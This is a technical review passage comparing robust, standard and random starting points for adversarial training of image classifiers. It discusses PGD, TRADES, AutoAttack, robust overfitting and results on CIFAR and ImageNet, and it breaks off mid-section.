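# Robust and standard pretrained backbones as starting points for adversarial training on a new task

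## Two training stages and three starting points

Adversarial training is a method for making an image classifier resistant to small malicious changes in its input. The training program alters each training image in the most damaging way it can find within a set limit, and the classifier learns from the altered image. The classifier's starting weights can be random, or they can come from pretraining, which is an earlier round of training on another, usually larger, collection of images. Pretraining can itself be ordinary or adversarial. A developer who wants a robust classifier for a new task therefore has three possible starting points, and the choice can affect both the finished classifier's accuracy under attack and the computation needed to train it.

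The choice of starting point matters because adversarial training is slow and the datasets for the new task are often small. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reports that adversarial training takes at least ten times as long as usual training. Yet nearly all the widely used pretrained networks in public repositories are standard ones, according to *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025).

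### Adversarial examples and the training objective

A classifier $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ computes one score per class for an image $x$ and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an altered image $x+\delta$ that looks the same as $x$ to a person but changes the classifier's prediction to a wrong one. To make "looks the same" measurable, researchers most often limit the largest change to any single pixel value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$. This limit is called the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. Digital images usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows every value in the image to move up or down by at most eight levels, and a budget of 4/255 by at most four.

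Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct class and $L$ is normally the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to $y$. The inner maximization attacks the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network on the perturbed images that the attack produces. If the loss is small at the true inner maximum, no perturbation within the budget can fool the classifier on that image. In practice, training a deep network uses only an approximation of this maximum.

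The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the image, usually with some random noise added, and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t),y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has left the budget or the valid range from 0 to 255. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$, one step on three invented pixel values looks like this, in levels:

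| Original value | Value before the step | Gradient | After moving by 2 | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 103 | +0.02 | 105 | 105 |
| 100 | 107 | +0.0001 | 109 | 108 (edge of the budget) |
| 3 | 1 | −0.3 | −1 | 0 (no darker value exists) |

The program then recomputes the gradient at the new image and repeats. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven such steps. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, used the same recipe, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, used ten steps. Four steps can move a pixel value from its original level to the edge of the budget. Ten steps can move it across the full allowed band of sixteen levels, from one edge to the other, but seven cannot.

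Once the attack stops, the program computes the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image with respect to the weights, then updates the weights as in ordinary training. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this lowers the min-max objective for continuously differentiable functions and exact maximizers. Networks with the usual activation functions are not continuously differentiable, and PGD is not exact, so the support for this method is empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall consistently during training. They also found that networks of small capacity could collapse under this regime and predict one class for every image, although the same networks learned the task well from unperturbed images.

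### TRADES

A second widely used loss has separate terms for accuracy on unperturbed images and stability under attack. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split a classifier's error under attack into its error on unperturbed images and the share of images that it classifies correctly but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary, where a permitted perturbation can push them across. Their toy example shows that lowering one part can raise the other. Points lie on a line, and their labels alternate in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no error on unperturbed data but 100% error under attack, because the opposite label is always within $\varepsilon$. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has 50% error with or without an attack.

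Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each part. In the form now common for several classes it is

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy on the unperturbed image, $f_\theta$ now stands for the predicted class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty does not involve the label at all. It grows when the prediction changes under attack, whether or not the prediction was right. The attack inside the penalty is again PGD, run on the divergence, and it has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image because at the image itself the divergence is zero and so is its gradient.

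The weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unperturbed images. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. A value of 6 has become a common default for that dataset, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still uses it. Implementations differ in how they craft perturbations. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of pretrained networks, crafts them the same way for classic adversarial training and TRADES, by maximizing the cross-entropy.

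### Backbones and heads

Pretraining often uses ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs whose usual version has 1,000 classes. The final layer of a network trained on ImageNet sorts images into those classes, so practitioners remove it when the new task has different ones. They keep the rest of the network, called the backbone, which turns an image into a list of numerical features. They then add a head, usually a single linear layer that maps the features to the new classes. The head is not pretrained and normally starts from random weights.

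A standard backbone is pretrained on unperturbed images, with labels or through self-supervision. In self-supervision, the network learns from a task that needs no human labeling, such as predicting how far a program has rotated an image. A robust backbone is trained adversarially during pretraining, also with or without labels.

Training on the target task can then update all or part of the network. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the backbone and head, while linear probing freezes the backbone and updates only the head. Parameter-efficient methods train a small set of added or selected weights. Any of these becomes adversarial fine-tuning when the training images are adversarial. Even in adversarial linear probing, the gradient used to construct the attack passes through the frozen backbone, so the attack can exploit any weakness there, but training can adjust only the head.

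### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is ideally the share for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error, but experiments can only measure the share for which a particular attack fails to find such a perturbation. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and a weak attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

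Running PGD for more steps does not always make it a stronger test. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace its failures partly to its fixed step size, because the loss soon stops rising and further iterations add little. Another cause is the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss with respect to the image is nearly zero, and computer arithmetic can round it to exactly zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient to update the image, so a zero gradient leaves the image unchanged. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant is enough to cause this. The predictions stay the same and the network is as easy to fool as before, but the attack stalls and the measured robustness goes up.

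AutoAttack, the test that Croce and Hein built in response, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, halves it when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far.
- APGD on a loss that divides the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's by a further difference of scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect.
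- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Using varied attacks matters. On one CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy, robust accuracy was 79.7% under APGD with the cross-entropy loss but 41.2% under APGD with the rescaling-proof loss. AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the original paper for 48 of 49 published models, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein present it as a minimal test and do not claim that it finds every adversarial example. It has since become the common measure on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defended models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

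For networks with sound adversarial training, the correction is usually smaller, often two to five points, but it still matters here because the gap between starting points can be just as small. Chen and colleagues evaluate with 20-step PGD and Hua and colleagues compare backbones with 10-step PGD, both at 8/255, while *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses AutoAttack at 4/255. Comparing results within one of these studies is informative, but comparing them across studies is of very little use.

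### The grid and its two comparisons

Three starts and two kinds of training on the target task make six combinations. Write $R(\text{start}, \text{training})$ for the robust accuracy that each one reaches:

| Start | Standard training on the target task | Adversarial training on the target task |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | R(scratch, standard) | R(scratch, adversarial) |
| Standard backbone | R(standard, standard) | R(standard, adversarial) |
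| Robust backbone | R(robust, standard) | R(robust, adversarial) |

Chen and colleagues came closest to filling in the whole grid. They crossed the three starting points with standard and adversarial fine-tuning, of either the full network or the head side only, and reported eight of the twelve combinations. The left-hand column shows how much robustness, if any, survives when the target task gets only ordinary training. The right-hand column is the relevant one for someone who has already decided to train adversarially on the target task, and it allows two different subtractions.

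The gain over scratch is R(robust, adversarial) − R(scratch, adversarial). It measures the full benefit of robust pretraining, including benefits that any pretraining might bring, such as features learned from many more images. Those shared benefits could be considerable because additional data has room to help. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a wide network can fit the perturbed CIFAR-10 training images perfectly and still classify only 45.8% of perturbed test images correctly.

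The gain over standard is R(robust, adversarial) − R(standard, adversarial). It isolates what the adversarial examples at the pretraining stage contributed. The two gains are linked by an identity:

$$\underbrace{R(\text{robust},\text{adv}) - R(\text{scratch},\text{adv})}_{\text{gain over scratch}} = \big[R(\text{standard},\text{adv}) - R(\text{scratch},\text{adv})\big] + \underbrace{\big[R(\text{robust},\text{adv}) - R(\text{standard},\text{adv})\big]}_{\text{gain over standard}}$$

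Suppose, with invented numbers, that adversarial training reaches 45% from scratch, 52% from a standard backbone and 53% from a robust one. The robust backbone gains eight points over scratch, but an existing standard checkpoint would have provided seven of them. If the standard backbone reached only 38%, the robust one would still gain eight points over scratch, but the standard one would be seven points worse than scratch and fifteen worse than the robust one.

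Headline figures often give only the gain over adversarial training from scratch. In their abstract, Hendrycks and colleagues report a gain of roughly ten points over scratch, and their main results table has no row for a standard backbone. The 3.83-point gain in Chen and colleagues' abstract is also over scratch, but their full results include the standard start, so readers can calculate the gain over a standard backbone. Hua and colleagues compare robust and standard backbones directly.

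Either subtraction is reliable only to the extent that its two cells match, because the architecture, pretraining images, set of trainable weights, length of training, budget and test attack all affect $R$. Experimenters who download their backbones cannot always match the architecture and pretraining images, because a public robust checkpoint may have no standard counterpart trained on the same images with the same recipe.

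## Supervised adversarial pretraining on a large labelled dataset

In 2018 He and colleagues found that, on large datasets, a network that starts from random weights catches up with a pretrained one if it trains for long enough, so pretraining seemed only to save time. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted this for clean accuracy and asked whether it also held for accuracy under attack. They had some reason to expect a difference, because Schmidt and colleagues had speculated that closing the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images would take many more images from the same task. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that images from another dataset might work instead if the network was trained on them under attack, a procedure they called adversarial pretraining.

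### The 2019 experiment

Hendrycks and colleagues used a Wide ResNet 28-10, an image classifier 28 layers deep and ten times as wide as the basic design. They first trained it adversarially on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, shrinking the photographs to 32×32 pixels to match the CIFAR images. They then adversarially fine-tuned the whole network for five epochs (passes through the training images) on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images spread over 100 classes. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was 0.001. They describe training from scratch for 100 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.1. The budget was 8/255 throughout, with ten PGD steps in training and twenty in testing.

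| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, from scratch | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Robust backbone, full adversarial fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy rose by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 9.2 on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy barely changed. Hendrycks and colleagues also froze the robust backbone and adversarially trained only the last layer. Robust accuracy was then 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly higher than when an entire network was adversarially trained from scratch, so the frozen features must already have been considerably resistant to attack.

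ImageNet contains many dogs, birds, frogs and trucks, which are also CIFAR-10 classes, so the backbone might have learned those classes in advance. To check this, Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes from ImageNet and repeated the procedure on a much narrower network, a Wide ResNet 40-2. Robust accuracy was 1.04 points lower than with all 1,000 classes. They describe this as a quick check, and it compares only one network trained each way, so the exact figure is a rough estimate. Even so, class overlap is unlikely to explain most of the gain. The check doesn't test whether the number of images matters, because the remaining 847 classes still contain roughly a million photographs.

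The type of attack used in pretraining apparently mattered too. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct class and succeeds with any wrong prediction, while a targeted attack pushes the prediction towards one chosen wrong class. Earlier adversarial training on ImageNet had used targeted attacks, but Hendrycks and colleagues used untargeted ones. They state that pretraining with targeted attacks, or with none, does not give substantial robustness.

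That remark about pretraining with no attack is the most interesting sentence in the paper for comparing robust and standard backbones, but neither the paper nor its supplement gives a number for it. Hendrycks and colleagues also do not state whether adversarial fine-tuning followed the pretraining in those trials. If it did, they had evidence of a large gain over a standard backbone. Otherwise, the remark means only that ordinary training leaves a network defenseless, which the first row of the table already shows.

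### The same network under stronger attacks

Twenty PGD steps are a mild test by current standards. In the supplement, 100 steps lowered the CIFAR-10 figure only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside researcher, Marius Mosbach, then used 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts, meaning he ran the attack up to 1,000 times from different starting noise and counted an image as robust only if every run failed. Accuracy fell to 52.9% on the 1,000 test images he used, so the standard error is about 1.6 points.

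RobustBench lists the network's accuracy under AutoAttack as 54.92%, 2.5 points below the published figure and consistent with Mosbach's estimate. The drop is larger on CIFAR-100, from 33.5% to 28.42%.

The headline gain is still almost eleven points under AutoAttack, because the older network also loses accuracy. RobustBench lists that network, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, at 44.04%. The problem is the choice of this network as the baseline.

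### Robust overfitting in the comparison network

In ordinary training, running for longer seldom harms accuracy on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarial training behaves differently. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a learning rate that dropped at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first drop, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% against ten-step PGD. It then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on the perturbed training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. Converted from their error rates, the figures are:

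| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the same spike and decline for a smaller network, a ResNet-18, again just after the first learning-rate drop at epoch 100.

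Early stopping was the simplest and best remedy that Rice and colleagues found. It means saving the network at intervals and keeping the version with the highest robust accuracy on images held out from training. Using 1,000 held-out images to choose the version, a ResNet-18 reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, against 53.3% when they chose it using the test set itself. Penalties on large weights did no better, and neither did two popular ways of altering the training images, masking out a patch or blending pairs of images. Larger networks reached higher robust accuracy but still lost much of it when training continued.

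Early stopping changed the ranking of methods. TRADES had appeared clearly superior to plain adversarial training, but its published result came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping matched the early-checkpoint TRADES result.

The same correction applies to adversarial pretraining. Robust overfitting has much less time to develop in five epochs of fine-tuning at a small learning rate than in 100 epochs of training from scratch. Hendrycks and colleagues lowered the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden drops, but that would not have protected their baseline. Rice and colleagues tried several smoother schedules, and all of them led to overfitting and lower peak robust accuracy.

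The CIFAR-10 baseline may not have been a new run, because its clean and robust accuracies match to the decimal those that Mądry and colleagues had published for their own network. If Hendrycks and colleagues reused those figures, the two rows of their table also differ in architecture, since RobustBench lists the Mądry network as a Wide ResNet 34-10. Either way, 45.8% is a poor estimate of what training from scratch can achieve.

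For the same architecture, a better estimate of the gain over training from scratch on CIFAR-10 is about half a point, down from 11.6 points. Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet 28-10 from scratch with early stopping and measured 57.7% accuracy under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ran the same attack on the adversarially pretrained network and measured 58.2%. Rice and colleagues chose their checkpoint on the test set, but their held-out experiment suggests that this raised their result by only a few tenths of a point.

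Results under AutoAttack are similar. RobustBench lists the early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues at 53.42%, though this is a larger Wide ResNet 34-20. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports 55.19% for TRADES on a Wide ResNet 28-10 with no extra images, averaged over three runs, which is marginally above the pretrained network's 54.92%. The pretrained network still has higher clean accuracy, at 87.1% against 85.3% for the early-stopped network and 84.3% for TRADES. This is useful because a developer can often trade some clean accuracy for robustness by changing the loss. In the original table, by contrast, clean accuracies were equal and robust accuracies were far apart.

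The evidence for CIFAR-100 is thinner but more favourable to pretraining. RobustBench lists the pretrained network at 28.42% and that of Rice and colleagues at 18.95%, but the latter is a small ResNet-18, so the comparison is uneven. Its score is also much closer to the 21.4% that they measured at the end of training than to their best of 28.1%, so the leaderboard may list an overfitted version. Three Wide ResNet 34-10 networks from 2020 that used no extra data offer a fairer comparison, with scores of 24.57%, 26.94% and 28.86%. The strongest of them relied on an additional technique that perturbs the weights as well as the images during training. Pretraining plausibly retains more of its value here because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. Measuring that value would require a well-tuned baseline trained from scratch on the same architecture.

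Robust backbones can also overfit. When Rice and colleagues continued to train a publicly released robust ImageNet network, its robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5% (last row of the table above). Someone who pretrains a backbone adversarially therefore also has to decide when to stop pretraining.

### Extra images as a rival explanation

Any remaining gain over training from scratch could come from better starting weights or from the more than one million extra images. One way to separate these explanations is to pretrain on the target images alone, as Chen and colleagues did with self-supervision. Another is to skip pretraining and add the extra images to adversarial training on the target task.

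There is a theoretical reason to think that a shortage of images limits robustness in particular. Carmon and colleagues analyze a simplified problem that Schmidt and colleagues had introduced. Each example has a label $y = \pm 1$ and $d$ features,

$$x = y\mu + \sigma z,$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed pattern with features of size about 1, $z$ is random noise and $\sigma$ is the noise level. The learner estimates $\mu$ by averaging $y_i x_i$ over $n$ examples, then classifies a new input by the sign of its product with the estimate. The estimate is off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in every feature.

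Up to constant factors, a short calculation gives the number of examples needed. The true pattern contributes about $d$ to the score. An attacker who can shift every feature by $\varepsilon$ lowers the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the estimate's absolute values, which is about $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ when errors dominate the estimate. Resisting the attack then requires $n > \varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. Without an attacker, the errors in different features partly cancel, and about $n_0 = \sigma^4/d$ examples are enough for reasonable clean accuracy. Dividing one by the other gives

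$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{n_0} = \varepsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n_0}},$$

so for a fixed $n_0$ and $\varepsilon$ the extra demand for examples grows with the number of features. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method can avoid this demand, apart from a logarithmic factor. Carmon and colleagues added that most of the examples need no labels. A first classifier trained on $n_0$ labeled examples can guess labels for the rest, and the total number of examples rises only by a constant factor.

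Carmon and colleagues then tried this on photographs. CIFAR-10 is a labeled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, so they searched that collection for 500,000 more pictures that resembled the ten classes, leaving out any close to a test image. A standard classifier predicted the labels. The researchers trained another Wide ResNet 28-10 with TRADES on these and the original 50,000 images. It reached 62.5% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack, compared with 57.4% for the adversarially pretrained network and 55.4% for TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone. They caution that the comparison with adversarial pretraining is less direct, because the external images and the training method both differ.

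Their other experiments help to identify what the additional images contribute:

- On SVHN at 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with the 73,000 core training images, 86.0% with a further 531,000 images and guessed labels, and 86.4% when those images had their true labels. The images themselves account for nearly all of the benefit.
- Ordinary training on the enlarged CIFAR-10 set gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The extra images help robustness only when the network trains on them adversarially.
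- A fifth of the additional CIFAR-10 images provided roughly half the gain, although Carmon and colleagues warn that tuning difficulties blur this trend.
- Robustness still improved noticeably when only half of the added images were relevant.

Rice and colleagues confirmed that this benefit is separate from early stopping. Adding the same 500,000 images raised the robust accuracy of their ResNet-18's best checkpoint from 53.3% to 59.8%. This was the only significant improvement over early stopping that they found.

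Images added in this way have to fit the task, because each one is labelled with one of the target's classes. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that going from 200,000 to 500,000 additional images raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points, but concluded that the images must be close to CIFAR-10 to be useful. Suitable images become scarcer as more are taken from the larger collection. Pretraining images don't have to match the target task, since the ImageNet photographs keep their own labels, and the experiment with 153 classes removed shows that unrelated photographs still help. This is an advantage for tasks that lack a large pool of similar photographs.

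Image generators have weakened the case for pretraining on a large labelled dataset. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model, which creates pictures by gradually removing noise, on the CIFAR-10 training images alone. They specified the class of each generated picture, so the pictures needed no separate labelling. For their smallest set, they generated five million pictures and kept the million that a standard classifier rated highest. Each training batch mixed original and generated pictures, with 30% originals for this set and 20% for larger ones. An epoch was still 50,000 images. Wang and colleagues report that the generated images eliminated robust overfitting.

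The following CIFAR-10 results all come from a Wide ResNet 28-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Network | Extra images | Stage where they enter | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* | None | None | 84.33% | 55.19% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | More than 1 million ImageNet photographs | Pretraining | 87.11% | 54.92% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 photographs with guessed labels | Target task | 89.69% | 59.53% |
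| Wang and colleagues | 1 million generated | Target task | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 million generated | Target task | 92.44% | 67.31% |

On CIFAR-100 the same architecture reached 35.65% with a million generated images and 38.83% with 50 million, against 28.42% for adversarial pretraining.

These rows differ in training recipe as well as images. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned for only five epochs, while Wang and colleagues trained for 400 epochs in the fourth row and 2,400 in the fifth, with a different activation function and averaged weights. The table therefore does not show how good the 2019 backbone would have been with a modern recipe on the target task, or whether a robust start would still help when generated images are added. It does rule out treating the original 11.6 points as the value of a better initialization, because more images in target-task training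 yield gains of that size without a robust backbone.

How much a generator helps also depends on its training data. Wang and colleagues tested this on TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with smaller images. An earlier network trained without generated images had reached 21.56%. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.40%, while a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. A large external dataset was therefore still valuable for this harder task, and training a generator on it is an alternative to using it for adversarial pretraining.

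### The current record on CIFAR-10

In a copy of RobustBench dated 2 April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained this network, a very large Wide ResNet 94-16, with 300 million synthetic images and no external dataset in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. To plan the training, they fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robustness from network size, the number of images and the quality of the synthetic ones.

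The second entry adds an operation called MeanSparse to this same network after training. Its robust accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would be a new record, but an attack adapted to the added operation lowers it to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks networks by their lowest robust accuracy under any known attack.

The Bartoldson network still held the record in mid-2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists it first, and *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard, none published after 2024. Stronger networks may exist that nobody has submitted.

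Each of the ten highest entries relies on a network trained with 20 million to 300 million synthetic images. The adversarially pretrained network of Hendrycks and colleagues now ranks sixtieth. Size explains part of the gap, since most of the leading networks are far larger than a Wide ResNet 28-10, but two of the ten use that architecture and still score more than twelve points higher.

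## Self-supervised pretraining with and without adversarial examples

The value of better starting weights is easier to isolate when pretraining adds no new images. In their main experiment, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in June 2020, Chen and colleagues pretrained on the CIFAR-10 training images without labels, then fine-tuned on the same images with labels. They made a standard and a robust version of each backbone.

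### Three tasks that need no labels

In self-supervised pretraining, a program alters an image and keeps a record of what it did. The network then has to work out the alteration from the image alone. Chen and colleagues used three such tasks:

- **Rotation.** The program turns the image by a random multiple of 90 degrees, and the network picks the angle.
- **Jigsaw.** The program cuts the image into patches and shuffles them, and the network predicts the rearrangement.
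- **Selfie.** The program hides some patches, and the network picks the patch that belongs in a given gap.

Trinh, Luong and Le designed the last task in *Selfie* (2019), adapting it from the training of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. The network chooses among existing patches, with the wrong candidates taken from elsewhere in the same image, so it never has to predict exact pixel values. Convolutional layers turn each patch into features, and a second network summarizes the visible patches before the choice. Only the convolutional weights carry over to fine-tuning.

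These tasks don't use class labels such as "cat" or "truck", so they help with classification only if solving them requires features that also separate the classes. For example, a network that can tell when a horse is upside down has probably learned something about legs.

### Attacks without class labels

All three tasks are classification problems with a known correct answer, so PGD works on them without modification. The attack raises the loss on the pretraining task instead of the loss on the image's class:

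$$\min_{\theta_p,\,\theta_{pc}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell_p\big(\theta_p, \theta_{pc};\, x+\delta\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta_p$ is the backbone, $\theta_{pc}$ is a temporary classifier for the pretraining task, and $\ell_p$ is that task's loss. Fixing $\delta = 0$ gives standard pretraining. Suppose the program has turned a photograph by 90 degrees and the network gives this angle a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. PGD might find a perturbation that lowers the probability to 0.3 and raises the loss to 1.2. The weight update then raises the probability that the network gives to 90 degrees for the perturbed photograph.

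This training makes the backbone resistant to perturbations that disguise the angle, which may differ from those that make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* that this mismatch between tasks is why robustness from self-supervised pretraining is easily lost later.

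Some self-supervised tasks have no classes, so the attack needs a different loss. *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) hides 75% of an image's patches and trains a network to reconstruct the whole image from the rest. Its attack perturbs the visible patches to maximize the reconstruction error, and the network learns to recover the unperturbed original. Contrastive methods, which train a network to give similar features to different views of the same image, use yet another loss.

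### What the classifier inherits

For classification, Chen and colleagues used ResNet-50v2, a convolutional network of about 50 layers arranged in four blocks. The first three blocks started from the pretrained weights, while the fourth block and the head started from random weights in every run.

Chen and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with partial fine-tuning, which freezes the three inherited blocks and trains everything after them. Partial fine-tuning still trains far more of the network than linear probing does, because the fourth block alone holds roughly 60% of the weights in the usual layout of this architecture.

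They set aside a tenth of the training images for validation and fine-tuned for 100 epochs. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 30 and again at epoch 50. Adversarial training used ten PGD steps and testing used twenty. The paper gives the perturbation budget as 8/225, almost certainly a typo for 8/255.

### Adversarial fine-tuning from each start

These are the results of adversarial training with every weight trainable. The last column gives the epoch of the checkpoint that Chen and colleagues report:

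| Start | Pretraining task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | None | 84.72% | 47.22% | 99 |
| Standard backbone | Selfie | 85.56% | 50.42% | 60 |
| Standard backbone | Rotation | 86.66% | 50.95% | 45 |
| Standard backbone | Jigsaw | 85.18% | 50.94% | 46 |
| Robust backbone | Selfie | 86.02% | 51.05% | 50 |
| Robust backbone | Rotation | 85.66% | 50.40% | 46 |
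| Robust backbone | Jigsaw | 84.50% | 49.61% | 48 |

Compared with random initialization, standard pretrained backbones improve robust accuracy by 3.2 to 3.7 points, and robust ones improve it by 2.4 to 3.8. Both also reach the reported checkpoint in roughly half as many epochs.

Robust pretraining has almost no advantage over standard pretraining. The robust backbone is 0.63 points ahead with Selfie, but 0.55 points behind with Rotation and 1.33 behind with Jigsaw. Averaged over the three tasks, the standard backbones reach 50.8% robust accuracy in about 50 epochs, and the robust ones reach 50.4% in 48. Average clean accuracy is 85.8% with standard pretraining and 85.4% with robust pretraining.

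These averages are one reading of the table. Chen and colleagues instead conclude that adversarial fine-tuning provides most of the robustness, while robust pretraining mainly speeds up fine-tuning. Robust pretraining is faster than training from scratch, taking 46 to 50 epochs instead of 99. But it is hardly faster than standard pretraining, since it saved ten epochs with Selfie but took one more with Rotation and two more with Jigsaw. Chen and colleagues also observe that standard pretraining saves almost half the epochs.

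The same qualification applies to their headline gain of 3.83 points over training from scratch, which comes from the robust Selfie backbone. The standard Selfie backbone already provides 3.20 of those points.

Half-point differences in this table could easily be chance. With 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a point, and the table gives one figure per combination with no repeated runs. Jigsaw's deficit is larger, but the paper gives two figures for the robust Jigsaw network's robust accuracy, 49.61% in the main table and 48.83% in two later ones. The lower figure would bring the average for robust backbones down to 50.1%. The evidence is too weak to show that robust pretraining did harm, but it makes a benefit of more than about a point unlikely under this recipe.

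The training recipe may have contributed to the tie. Its starting learning rate of 0.1 is the highest used in Rotation and Jigsaw pretraining, and 100 times the rate Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika used to fine-tune their ImageNet network. More than 40 epochs of training starting at that rate could have erased much of the difference between the two backbones. A lower starting rate might preserve more of it, but the grid contains no such run.

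### A weak baseline from scratch

The gain over training from scratch looks more reliable, at about three points for nearly every backbone. But it is measured against a baseline of 47.22%, and there are two reasons to think that baseline is too low.

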